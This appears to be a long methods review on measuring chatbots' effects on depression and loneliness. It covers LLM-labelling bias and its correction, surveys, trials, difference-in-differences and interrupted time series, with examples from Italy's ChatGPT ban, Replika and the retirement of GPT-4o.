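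If the labelling model has the same error rates in both groups, its errors make a harm look smaller but don't create one. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 companion users and 500 of 10,000 assistant users become distressed, and the labelling model correctly flags 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 800 + 450 = 1,250 companion users and 400 + 475 = 875 assistant users, so the difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.75. In general, equal error rates multiply the true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here.

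Now suppose the companion has no effect, and 500 people in each group become distressed. The companion answers ordinary complaints with lines like "I'm so sorry you're hurting". The labelling model processes whole conversations, and this tone leads it to flag 8% of companion users who are not distressed, while the rate for the assistant's users stays at 5%. It flags 400 + 760 = 1,160 companion users and 875 assistant users. The companion's tone alone makes it appear to raise the risk of distress by a third.

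Labelling only the users' messages would remove part of this bias, but users may pick up the companion's language. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) documents a similar error in 1.25 million comments on news articles. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, flagged as toxic 12% of harmless comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with at least four uses of it. Commenters address each other more often deeper in a thread, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply under Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 under human labels. Showing Haiku the preceding comment made the false increase larger. Haiku did not have this bias against "you" in conversations with chatbots, but another feature of those conversations could cause the same kind of error.

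High labelling accuracy does little to prevent bias in the estimated effect. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug study with a true effect of 1.0. A labeller with 85% accuracy and random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers with about 94% accuracy, each of which missed more cases in one group than in the other, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. Consistent labels don't help much either. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, five separate runs agreed almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99, but a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

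Errors in labelling the exposure can be just as damaging. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to identify remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings and then compared their pay with that of other jobs. Nearly all the jobs it labelled remote were remote, so the usual check of flagged records would have found few errors. But the model missed 55% of remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than similar ones it identified, so the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. In 200 new samples of the same size drawn from the data, the uncorrected 95% interval never contained the true value. More data would have narrowed the interval without correcting the estimate. A study of flattering replies could fail in the same way if the labelling model identified crude praise but missed the subtle agreement that does more harm.

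### Correcting the labels by hand

The best remedy is for people to label a random sample themselves. In prediction-powered inference, researchers average the machine's labels over everyone and then add the average difference between the human and machine labels in the sample:

corrected risk = machine's risk for everyone + (human risk in sample − machine's risk in sample).

In the sympathetic companion example, the machine flags 11.6% of companion users. Researchers check 1,000 companion users, and in a typical sample they find 50 true cases, while the machine flagged 116. The correction is 5.0% − 11.6% = −6.6 points, and adding it to the machine's 11.6% gives a corrected risk of 5.0%. The same procedure for the assistant gives 8.75% − 3.75% = 5.0%, so the two risks are equal and the false effect disappears.

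However, a labelling model this poor makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the corrected risk for companion users is about 0.9 points, compared with 0.7 if the researchers had used only the 1,000 human labels. A model that was wrong about only 1% of users would make the estimate as precise as one from more than 3,000 human labels. A later refinement, called power tuning, gives the model's labels less influence when they are less informative.

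A related method, design-based supervised learning, remains valid however biased the machine's labels are. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), it requires only that researchers know each record's probability of being selected for human labelling and that this probability is never close to zero. Replacing the machine's label with the human one wherever both exist does not protect against this bias, because the machine's errors remain in the records that have no human label.

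Measuring the model's overall error rates and applying a standard formula is not enough either. When Yue and Vance did this, Haiku's false increase more than doubled, to 2.02 points per level, because the formula assumes that errors are equally common throughout a thread. Researchers should therefore check each group separately. They also need to include conversations that the model did not flag.

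Checkers shouldn't know the outcome or, if it can be hidden, the user's persona. In Farahat's study, a reader's judgments of whether jobs were remote tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salaries were visible as when they were hidden, although the difference could have been due to chance. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5–10% of the texts. For a provider with a million conversations, that would mean labeling at least 50,000, which is probably unnecessary because precision depends mostly on the number checked and hardly at all on the percentage. Yue and Vance needed only about a thousand human labels to rule out Haiku's trend.

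Checking by hand requires someone to read conversations that users may have thought were private. Anthropic built Clio so that its employees wouldn't have to do this. Providers could ask a random sample of users for permission, but those who agree may write differently from those who refuse.

Human readers also see only what users typed, so they can correct the machine's label for a conversation without learning whether the person was depressed. Researchers could instead give a depression questionnaire to a random sample of each group, use the scores as the standard, and treat the machine's labels as predictions of those scores. The correction would then cover distress that users never mentioned to the chatbot, if nearly everyone in the sample answered.

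## Does using AI cause depression or loneliness?

Three American studies published in 2026 asked people about their mood directly instead of inferring it from what they typed, and their results seem to disagree. A large survey linked daily AI use to depression. In a second study, based on earlier data, the same team followed people over several months and found no effect. In a randomised trial, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. The three studies compared different things, which explains most of the disagreement.

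### A survey of 20,847 adults

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025, of whom 10.3% said they used AI at least daily. They measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often people had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, according to *Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention for Elevated Symptoms of Depression*.

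Daily users scored an average of 7.4, compared with 6.3 for everyone else. After adjusting for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, the team found that people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.62), and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37). Daily users also had 29% higher odds of scoring 10 or more, the usual threshold for referring someone for treatment. Before adjustment, 32.0% of daily users and 25.9% of the others reached that threshold.

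Social media use did not explain the association, since people who used AI often were no more likely to use social media often. Personal use of AI was associated with slightly higher scores, but use for work or school was not. The largest odds ratio, 1.54, was among people aged 45 to 64, although according to the abstract the association was strongest in younger users. The association was not significant among people aged 18 to 24, but only 214 of them used AI daily, which is too few to rule out an association.

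Perlis and colleagues say that their results are equally consistent with AI causing depression and with depression leading people to use AI. Chat histories make the second explanation plausible. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers 766 people who answered a version of the same questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms talked to ChatGPT more about loneliness, relationships and mental health, especially late at night. People who are already unhappy may therefore use chatbots more because they want support, although the histories don't show whether the unhappiness or the chatbot use came first.

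The association could also come from how people answered the survey. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, the psychologist Chris Ferguson points out that people with depression tend to overestimate their use of technology. Very little overestimation would be needed. Suppose that 5,000 of 20,000 adults are depressed, and that exactly 10% of depressed people and 10% of the others use AI daily. Now suppose that 125 depressed people who use it a few times a week answer "every day". The survey then finds 625 daily users among the 5,000 depressed people and 1,500 among the other 15,000, which gives an odds ratio of

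(625 × 13,500) / (1,500 × 4,375) ≈ 1.29.

Wrong answers from only 2.5% of the depressed people would be enough to produce the odds ratio that the real survey found. Nobody knows whether this happened, but usage logs would show how often people really used AI.

### Following the same people over time

The same eight researchers also used earlier waves of their survey to emulate a trial, in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). Of the 19,099 adults they started with, 15.0% used AI several times a week or more, and 3,109 answered a later survey. After weighting, the change in depressive symptom scores was 0.18 points lower among frequent users than among other people, where lower scores mean fewer symptoms. The 95% interval ran from −0.94 to 0.59, so the data are compatible with a small benefit, no effect or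 a small harm.

Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, questioned 400 British patients every two weeks and found that they tended to report feeling better once their score had fallen by about 1.7 to 2 points. The largest average harm within the emulation's interval, 0.59 points, is about a third of the improvement patients tended to notice. This comparison is rough because the patients who felt worse had changed by less than those who felt better, so people may notice smaller changes when they are getting worse.

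The survey's estimates of 1.08 and 0.86 are both above the emulation's interval. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes Perlis and colleagues suggesting that confounding may explain the earlier associations. It may well explain them, but the emulation also differs from a real trial of AI use in ways that could hide a harm.

| Part of the protocol | A trial of starting to use AI | The emulation |
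|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who do not yet use AI | Adults in an online survey, including established users |
| Strategies | A specified kind and amount of use, or none | Any use several times a week or more, against less use or none |
| Assignment | Random | People's own choice, with weights for measured differences |
| Time zero | The first day of use | The day of a survey, perhaps more than a year after first use |
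| Follow-up | Nearly everyone | 16.3% of participants, for less than seven months |
| Outcome | Symptoms measured repeatedly | Symptoms in the two weeks before the later survey |

Including established users matters most. Suppose a chatbot raises new users' depression or loneliness scores by 1 point in their first three months and has no further effect. A survey would correctly find these users 1 point worse off than similar people who had never used it. A study that followed them from their sixth month would correctly find no change, but it would miss the harm because their starting scores would already include it.

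The emulation also relied on people's own reports of how often they used AI. If the mistakes in these reports were unrelated to mood, they would have pulled the estimate towards zero. The group of frequent users included both people who used AI for spreadsheets and people who used it for companionship.

Because 84% of participants didn't return, the result depends heavily on who did. Weighting can make the people who returned resemble the original sample in age or earlier depression, but it can't correct for something that happened after the first survey, such as a frequent user becoming too depressed to fill in another one.

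The data are also old, collected between June 2024 and early January 2025, before many of today's models existed. In the survey that followed in spring 2025, 19% of adults used AI at least several times a week, so regular use was already spreading to new people.

The emulation is better evidence than the survey on whether continued frequent AI use made typical adults more depressed in late 2024, and it suggests that the average effect was small at most. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of starting to use AI, or of using the chatbots available now.

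### Two weeks without AI assistants

Neither study controlled who used AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

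Random assignment is valuable here because people often quit for reasons connected to how they feel. In the Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 people who returned after a year had given up chatbots. Some of them may have lost interest because they had made new friends, in which case their loneliness would have fallen anyway.

In the trial, loneliness fell by 0.099 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). An effect this size would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but its emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

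Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their chats. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had been replacing small exchanges with other people. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues while they couldn't use ChatGPT. However, 42% of the 14-day group's comments described little or no change in their social lives.

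The size of the effect is uncertain. The team planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what it found. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. With that much uncertainty, an estimate had to be about 0.09 or more to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant result in the expected direction would therefore have overstated it by at least three-quarters. The main analysis departed from the preregistered plan by using every survey wave instead of only the first and last, but a check closer to that plan gave similar estimates.

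#### Who took part, and what they knew

Participants rated their own loneliness, and they knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks. Someone who has just gone two weeks without ChatGPT may expect to feel closer to other people and so report less loneliness. Zhao and colleagues gave the control group a one-day break partly to make the purpose of the study harder to guess. Participants also didn't report better moods, which they probably would have done if they had simply been trying to please the researchers.

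But one result suggests that participants' answers weren't always reliable. Two weeks after the break, the 14-day group reported spending less time on AI than the control group, by 0.43 standard deviations. However, the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The 14-day group may have cut back on other assistants, or they may have overestimated how much their habits had changed.

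More people also dropped out of the control group than the 14-day group. By the end of the break, 74.3% of the control group, who were assigned to one day, were still answering surveys, compared with 85.9% of the 14-day group. Money may be the reason, since the bonus for complying was $5.71 in the control group and $80 in the 14-day group. If everyone who stayed in the control group would also have stayed in the 14-day group, then about 13.5% of the people who completed the longer break would have dropped out if assigned to the control group. To produce the whole result without any effect of AI, loneliness would have had to fall by 0.099 / 0.135 ≈ 0.73 standard deviations more in these people than in the others. A difference that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the result. Dropout had increased by the follow-up two weeks later, when 66% of the control group and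 76% of the 14-day group took part.

The trial also admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for comfort might refuse that offer, so the trial provides little evidence about the most attached users. An OpenAI grant helped pay participants, though Zhao and colleagues say the company had no role in the design or analysis.

### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

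A trial in which people stop using AI may underestimate the harm of using it, because some harms persist after people stop. A person who has spent a year asking ChatGPT for advice instead of friends may have lost touch with those friends, and two weeks is a short time to rebuild the friendships. If two weeks without AI lowers loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, starting to use AI could have raised it by more.

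The trial could also overestimate the harm, because taking a break has its own effects. Participants knew the break would end in two weeks, so they could postpone difficult tasks and treat the time as a holiday from screens. A break might make people more sociable even if starting to use AI had not made them less sociable. The trial also excluded people who had tried ChatGPT and quickly given it up, whatever their reason.

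The follow-up survey supports treating the two questions separately. Once the 14-day group could use AI again, the gap in loneliness between the groups was 0.164 standard deviations, slightly larger than during the break. It should have shrunk if loneliness depended only on how much AI people were currently using. Participants may have kept up their new social habits, although the dropouts make this less certain.

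Zhao and colleagues still had good reasons to study what happens when people stop using AI. Zhao told Dolan (2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*) that many experiments had already studied what happens when people start, but the effects of sustained use remained unclear. People who have never used AI are also becoming harder to recruit.

#### Trials that add conversations

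In a French trial described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Fortune (2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that people enjoyed the conversations. But the conversations made them lonelier, more depressed, more isolated and less satisfied with their lives.

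The French and American trials both suggest that AI use can increase loneliness, but they changed different kinds of use. In the American trial, Zhao and colleagues mostly removed practical help, while in the French trial, Fréget and colleagues added personal conversation. The French control group could also use AI, so that trial estimates the effect of an extra daily conversation rather than the effect of using AI at all. Some of that effect may come from thinking about personal problems every day. A control group that kept a diary could have tested this.

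In a smaller study, *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, 296 new university students spent two weeks messaging a chatbot, texting another student or keeping a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). A chatbot may therefore do little to help a lonely person, even if it does no harm.

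The French finding on depression conflicts more directly with a British trial. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder and assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics. The warmer versions had no discernible effect on emotional health compared with the colder ones (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05).

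People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the model only once. The British evidence suggests that a month of emotional conversations did no harm on average, whereas Fréget and colleagues found that personal conversations increased depressive feelings. The French comparison is stronger on this point because the British team did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. The French participants also chose their own tools, which may have behaved differently from the British team's model. The OpenAI and MIT trial can't resolve the conflict because everyone in it used ChatGPT.

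The American emulation and the deactivation trial do not conflict in this way. The emulation found no effect on depressive symptoms, and the trial found no significant effect on emotional state. The fall in loneliness does not contradict the emulation, because its main analysis did not cover loneliness.

The kind of AI people use may matter more than how much they use it. In a trial with 1,964 Mexican women in psychological distress, access to an AI mental health app improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations over six months (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026, *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*). *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between how often they used AI and depressive symptoms. But students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for companionship had slightly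 more. Like the American survey, this one can't establish cause, but it shows how opposite associations can cancel out when researchers combine all uses of AI.

### How a small average can hide serious harm

An average effect near zero is also compatible with severe harm to a few people. Suppose that using AI raises the PHQ-9 score of 1% of users by 10 points and does nothing to the other 99%. The average rises by

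0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.1 points.

A 10-point rise would take someone who starts at 6 from mild to moderately severe depression. If that happened to 1% of 900 million users, it would affect nine million people. But if everyone else's score stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.1, which is well inside the emulation's interval of −0.94 to 0.59. The upper end of that interval is compatible with a 10-point rise in 5.9% of frequent users.

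To check whether the effect varied between people, Perlis and colleagues used causal forests, a machine-learning method that uses measured characteristics to find groups in which an exposure has different effects. They found no significant variation (p = 0.81), but the test could easily have missed a small group. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, the analysis included about 470 of them, so a vulnerable group making up 1% of frequent users would be about five people. The method also can't identify a vulnerable group if the survey didn't ask about what makes its members vulnerable.

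Those five people might also be among the least likely to answer the second survey, and a person in hospital probably wouldn't answer at all. If people who had become severely depressed were half as likely to answer as other users, the average rise among those who answered would be only about 0.05 points. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't rule out harm to vulnerable people.

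*Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?* (Montag and Becker, 2026) argues that researchers should study AI alongside the genetic and environmental factors that contribute to mental illness. If a chatbot is dangerous mainly to people with a history of psychosis, for example, researchers need to record which participants have that history before they start using the chatbot, and recruit enough of these participants to estimate the effect on them separately.

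Kirk and colleagues' trial shows how individual responses can differ even when average emotional health doesn't. The team treated it as a sign of dependency when people liked the AI less as the month went on but felt sadder each week when their conversations ended. This pattern appeared in 23% of participants and was more common with warmer versions of the model. There was about one extra case for every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one. Measuring only average mood would have missed this growing attachment, though it isn't an illness.

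Researchers can make rare harms easier to detect by counting the people who get much worse. Given the spread of scores in the American survey, comparing average scores would require about 70,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points. If 2% of people get at least 10 points worse over the study period without AI, and 3% do with it, comparing these percentages would require only about 3,800 people in each group for the same chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should choose the 10-point threshold before they see the results.

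## What can launches, bans and withdrawals of models show?

People usually choose whether to use a chatbot, and whatever leads them to it, such as a divorce, may also affect their mood. Sometimes, though, their use changes because a government bans a chatbot, or because a provider launches a feature in one country first or withdraws a model overnight. Researchers call such a change a natural experiment if the people it affects did not choose it. Like the trial that paid people to give up AI assistants, a natural experiment changes people's use for reasons unrelated to how they feel, and it also reaches people who would never volunteer for a trial. But bans are not assigned to countries at random, so researchers still have to estimate what would have happened without them.

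### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a regulator in one country blocks a companion chatbot on 1 March, while a neighbouring country leaves it available. Researchers give a depression questionnaire in February and May to people in both countries who were using the chatbot in January.

| Average depression score | February | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 6.8 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
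| Country without the ban | 6.2 | 6.5 | +0.3 |

In May, people in the country with the ban still score slightly worse than people in the other country, which might suggest that the ban did no good. But they were 0.6 points worse to begin with. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed:

effect = (B₂ − B₁) − (N₂ − N₁) = (6.6 − 6.8) − (6.5 − 6.2) = −0.5 points,

where B and N are the average scores with and without the ban, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Anything that differs between the countries but stays constant, such as how readily people admit to feeling low, cancels out. So does anything that changes both scores by the same amount.

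The method assumes parallel trends: without the ban, the average score in the first country would have changed by as much as it did in the second. In symbols, E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0)] is the same in both countries, where Y(0) is a person's score without the ban. Whether this holds can depend on the scale. Suppose a ban does nothing, and the risk of depression rises by half in both countries, from 4% to 6% in one and from 2% to 3% in the other. The increases are equal as ratios but differ by one percentage point, and a difference-in-differences estimate based on percentage points would wrongly attribute that difference to the ban.

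Nobody can observe what would have happened in the first country without the ban, so researchers look for signs that the trends were not parallel. They check whether the two groups moved together in earlier months, and whether the method produces an "effect" for a date when nothing happened. They can also calculate how far the trends would have to diverge after the ban to overturn the result, and compare that with the largest divergence before the ban. None of these checks can rule out some other event that affected only one of the countries in March.

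### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the ban later that month. The models of that time are long out of date, but the ban is still useful to study because a whole country rarely loses access to a chatbot so suddenly.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that analysis with one of over 36,000 developers and reported nearly the opposite result. Less experienced developers in Italy became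 about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, relative to those in Austria, France and Spain. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically.

The result probably reversed because the two versions counted different things as output. The later paper combines several actions into one measure, mostly saved changes to code, and its separate estimates for software releases confirm the earlier result. The result of a study of AI and mental health could change just as easily if it counted crisis contacts instead of low moods.

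The 10% increase comes mostly from a decline outside Italy. Among less experienced developers, the chance of producing something on a given day rose by only about 0.5 percentage points in Italy, while it fell by 1.9 points in the other countries. The two days after the ban in this comparison, 3 and 4 April, were in the week before Easter, when many universities in Spain and Austria close for longer than those in Italy, so holidays could have produced part of the result.

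Kreitmeir and Raschky tested for seasonal effects by looking at actions that developers don't use ChatGPT for, such as creating a wiki page, and concluded that these effects were unlikely to explain the result. But if these actions are much rarer than saved changes to code, the test could easily miss a difference in holidays. They also found no significant divergence in earlier trends, but they checked only four days. Their margins of error are probably too narrow as well, because they calculated them as if developers were independent of each other, although anything else that happened in Italy that week would have affected all its developers together.

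### From the effect of a ban to the effect of use

After the ban, Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which let people get around such blocks. A comparison of countries therefore estimates the effect of the ban, which can be much smaller than the effect of using ChatGPT. Researchers can use instrumental variables to estimate the second effect from the first.

Suppose 30% of adults in a country use a chatbot every day, and a ban reduces this to 10%. The average depression score of all adults falls by 0.1 points as a result. If the ban affected mood only by stopping people from using the chatbot, the whole improvement must have occurred among the 20% who stopped, so

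effect of daily use on those who stopped = 0.1 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.5 points.

The ban serves as the instrument. An instrument must change the exposure, be unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the exposure. It must also push everyone in the same direction, so the ban must not lead anyone to start using the chatbot.

The estimate of 0.5 points applies only to people whose use the ban changed. It doesn't cover the 10% who kept using the chatbot through a VPN, who may be the most attached to it. Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. If annoyance at the ban raised everyone's score by 0.05 points, the average would fall by only 0.05, and the estimated effect of daily use would be 0.25 points, half the true figure.

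### When people choose their own start date

A launch, like a ban, can show a product's effects if some people get the product earlier than others for reasons unrelated to them. In late 2023 the petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool that drafts petitions, eleven weeks before giving it to Australians. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this gap for a difference-in-differences analysis. It treated access to the tool, rather than use, as the exposure because people chose whether to use it. Relying on one comparison country is risky, particularly since Australia held a national referendum two weeks into the comparison, but a second analysis that did not depend on Australia gave consistent results.

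Most people decide for themselves when to start using AI. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, studied such decisions in the browsing records of an American panel. Of 74,940 regularly active members, they kept the 2,041 who adopted a chatbot, meaning that they used one in three consecutive weeks. People who adopted later served as the comparison group for people who adopted earlier. For those who adopted in week g, the effect in week t is

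ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | adopted in week g] − E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | not yet adopted by week t],

where ATT stands for the average effect of the treatment on the treated, the people who had the exposure. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences. People who have already adopted never serve as the comparison, because the chatbot may still be changing their behaviour.

From about 20 weeks after adoption, people made 7.1 fewer web searches a week than expected, a drop of 22% from their earlier average of 32.7. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 14 fewer searches a week.

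Another result shows how estimates can go wrong when people choose when to adopt a model. Padilla and colleagues estimated that adopters made 152 fewer requests a week to education websites, compared with an average of 170 before adoption. Chatbots probably didn't replace nine-tenths of this traffic. The school year could also explain the drop, since a student who adopted ChatGPT in January reached the 20th week after adoption in June. If early adopters included more students than later ones did, their summer holidays would look like an effect of the chatbot. The team adjusted for visits to email, shopping and news sites, but those visits don't follow the school calendar.

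#### Companion users on Reddit

A person's reasons for starting to use a model matter even more when the outcome is mental health. Yuan and colleagues matched users of the companion chatbot Replika with similar Reddit users in three comparison groups: 5,849 people who had posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 5,657 who had posted about voice assistants, and 6,770 who had posted about neither. They measured how each person's language changed from the year before to the year after their first post in a Replika forum, or an equivalent date for the comparison groups. They used classifiers to estimate the share of posts and comments that expressed loneliness or symptoms of mental illness.

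| Extra change among Replika users, in percentage points | Against chatbot users | Against voice assistant users | Against neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |

Replika users also showed some changes for the better. They wrote more about other people, and their grief-related language became more positive relative to the chatbot and voice assistant groups. Some results depended on the method. In a simpler comparison of the matched groups, anxiety was 20% lower among Replika users than among voice assistant users, but the difference-in-differences analysis showed no significant change.

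The increase in loneliness could have come from events that led people to Replika. Suppose half of the Replika users went through a break-up a month before their first forum post. After the break-up, their share of lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% and stayed there, while everyone else's remained at 2%. For those who had a break-up, the average is 2.08% in the year before the first post and 3% in the year after. The average increase across all Replika users is 0.46 percentage points, which is close to the team's estimates, although Replika has no effect in this example. Matching on the earlier year would not prevent this error, because one bad month barely changes a yearly average. The team checked for parallel trends on smoothed graphs, where a rise in the last month could be hard to see.

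The exposure and the outcome are also both measured from posts. Someone who joins a Replika forum will naturally write about companionship and being alone, and the loneliness classifier was trained on posts from a forum for lonely people. It may therefore have detected a change in what users wrote about rather than in how lonely they felt. Some of these users joined shortly before February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. For them, the year after the first post includes both having a companion and losing that feature.

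### When a change reaches everyone at once

A worldwide launch leaves no unaffected country for comparison. Researchers can then use an interrupted time series, which compares a group with its own past. They fit a line to the period before the change and test whether the data depart from it afterwards:

Yₜ = α + βt + θDₜ + ψ(t − t₀)Dₜ,

where Y is the average outcome at time t, and D is 0 before the change at t₀ and 1 from then on. The old trend is β, any sudden jump is θ, and any change in slope is ψ. If average loneliness was rising by 0.1 points a month and jumps by an extra 0.3 when a new model arrives, β is 0.1 and θ is 0.3. To interpret θ and ψ as effects of the model, researchers must assume that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else relevant happened around the same time.

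In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version to 137,154 posts in Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to increase almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But the method allowed trends to change only at twelve major OpenAI releases over 34 months, roughly one every three months. If the releases had been evenly spaced, any turning point would have been within about six weeks of one of them, whatever its cause.

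Emotional posts are also measured as a share of all posts, and that total changes. If 50 of 1,000 posts are emotional and people then stop writing 500 of the others because ChatGPT is no longer a novelty, the emotional share doubles from 5% to 10% even though the number of emotional posts stays the same. Dai and colleagues did find that posts about basic use became less common. They say that formal causal claims would require further checks.

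Researchers can sometimes use a comparison group made up of something other than people, such as words. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) used a method called synthetic control to compare how often people said words that ChatGPT uses unusually often with how often they said a weighted mix of other words, whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's launch. This method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the use of the other words, but it may have influenced all language to some extent. A study of loneliness that compared chatbot users with non-users would face the same difficulty, because non-users may see less of friends who use chatbots.

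### The replacement and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, after protests, and then retired it on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day by then. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, the number would be several times larger.

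Many of the protesters were distressed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #keep4o posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all taking part in a campaign to bring the model back, so they can't show how common such feelings were among GPT-4o's users.

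*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 43 people with AI companions and interviews with 13. Participants found changes by AI companies more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. The researchers also ran an interrupted time series on posts in a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, with GPT-5's release as the interruption. Reddit limits how many posts researchers can retrieve, so they started with the forum's most popular and most recent posts, then collected more from the users they found. This sampling can create a false trend if popular posts come from different periods, or concern different topics, than ordinary ones.

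App reviews are more plentiful but no easier to interpret. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) linked 210,840 reviews of Character.AI to the app version available at the time. It labelled a version a "shock" if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars. Negative reviews of shock versions contained only slightly more angry and sad language than other negative reviews. But many shocks may be noise. If two equally good versions each had 40 reviews, and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, their averages would differ by more than 0.3 stars about 37% of the time. Different people also review each version, so a lower average doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

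The study that comes closest to analysing these withdrawals covers many events at once. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 occasions when a company changed or withdrew an AI companion, including GPT-4o's removal in August 2025. For 19 of them, they ran an interrupted time series on 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after, and adjusted for trends in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately. Several measures, including loneliness and depression, rose more when the change removed or restricted something that had supported the relationship.

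Do and colleagues chose events in a way that makes an increase likely. Their catalogue includes an event only if users lost all access to a companion or if there was a documented negative reaction, so it leaves out other changes that users accepted calmly. The study also measures forums, not individuals. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a day, of which 50 express anxiety. A company withdraws a model, and people who usually only read the forum add 500 posts, 100 of them anxious. The anxious share doubles from 5% to 10%, even if the new posters had been just as anxious the week before.

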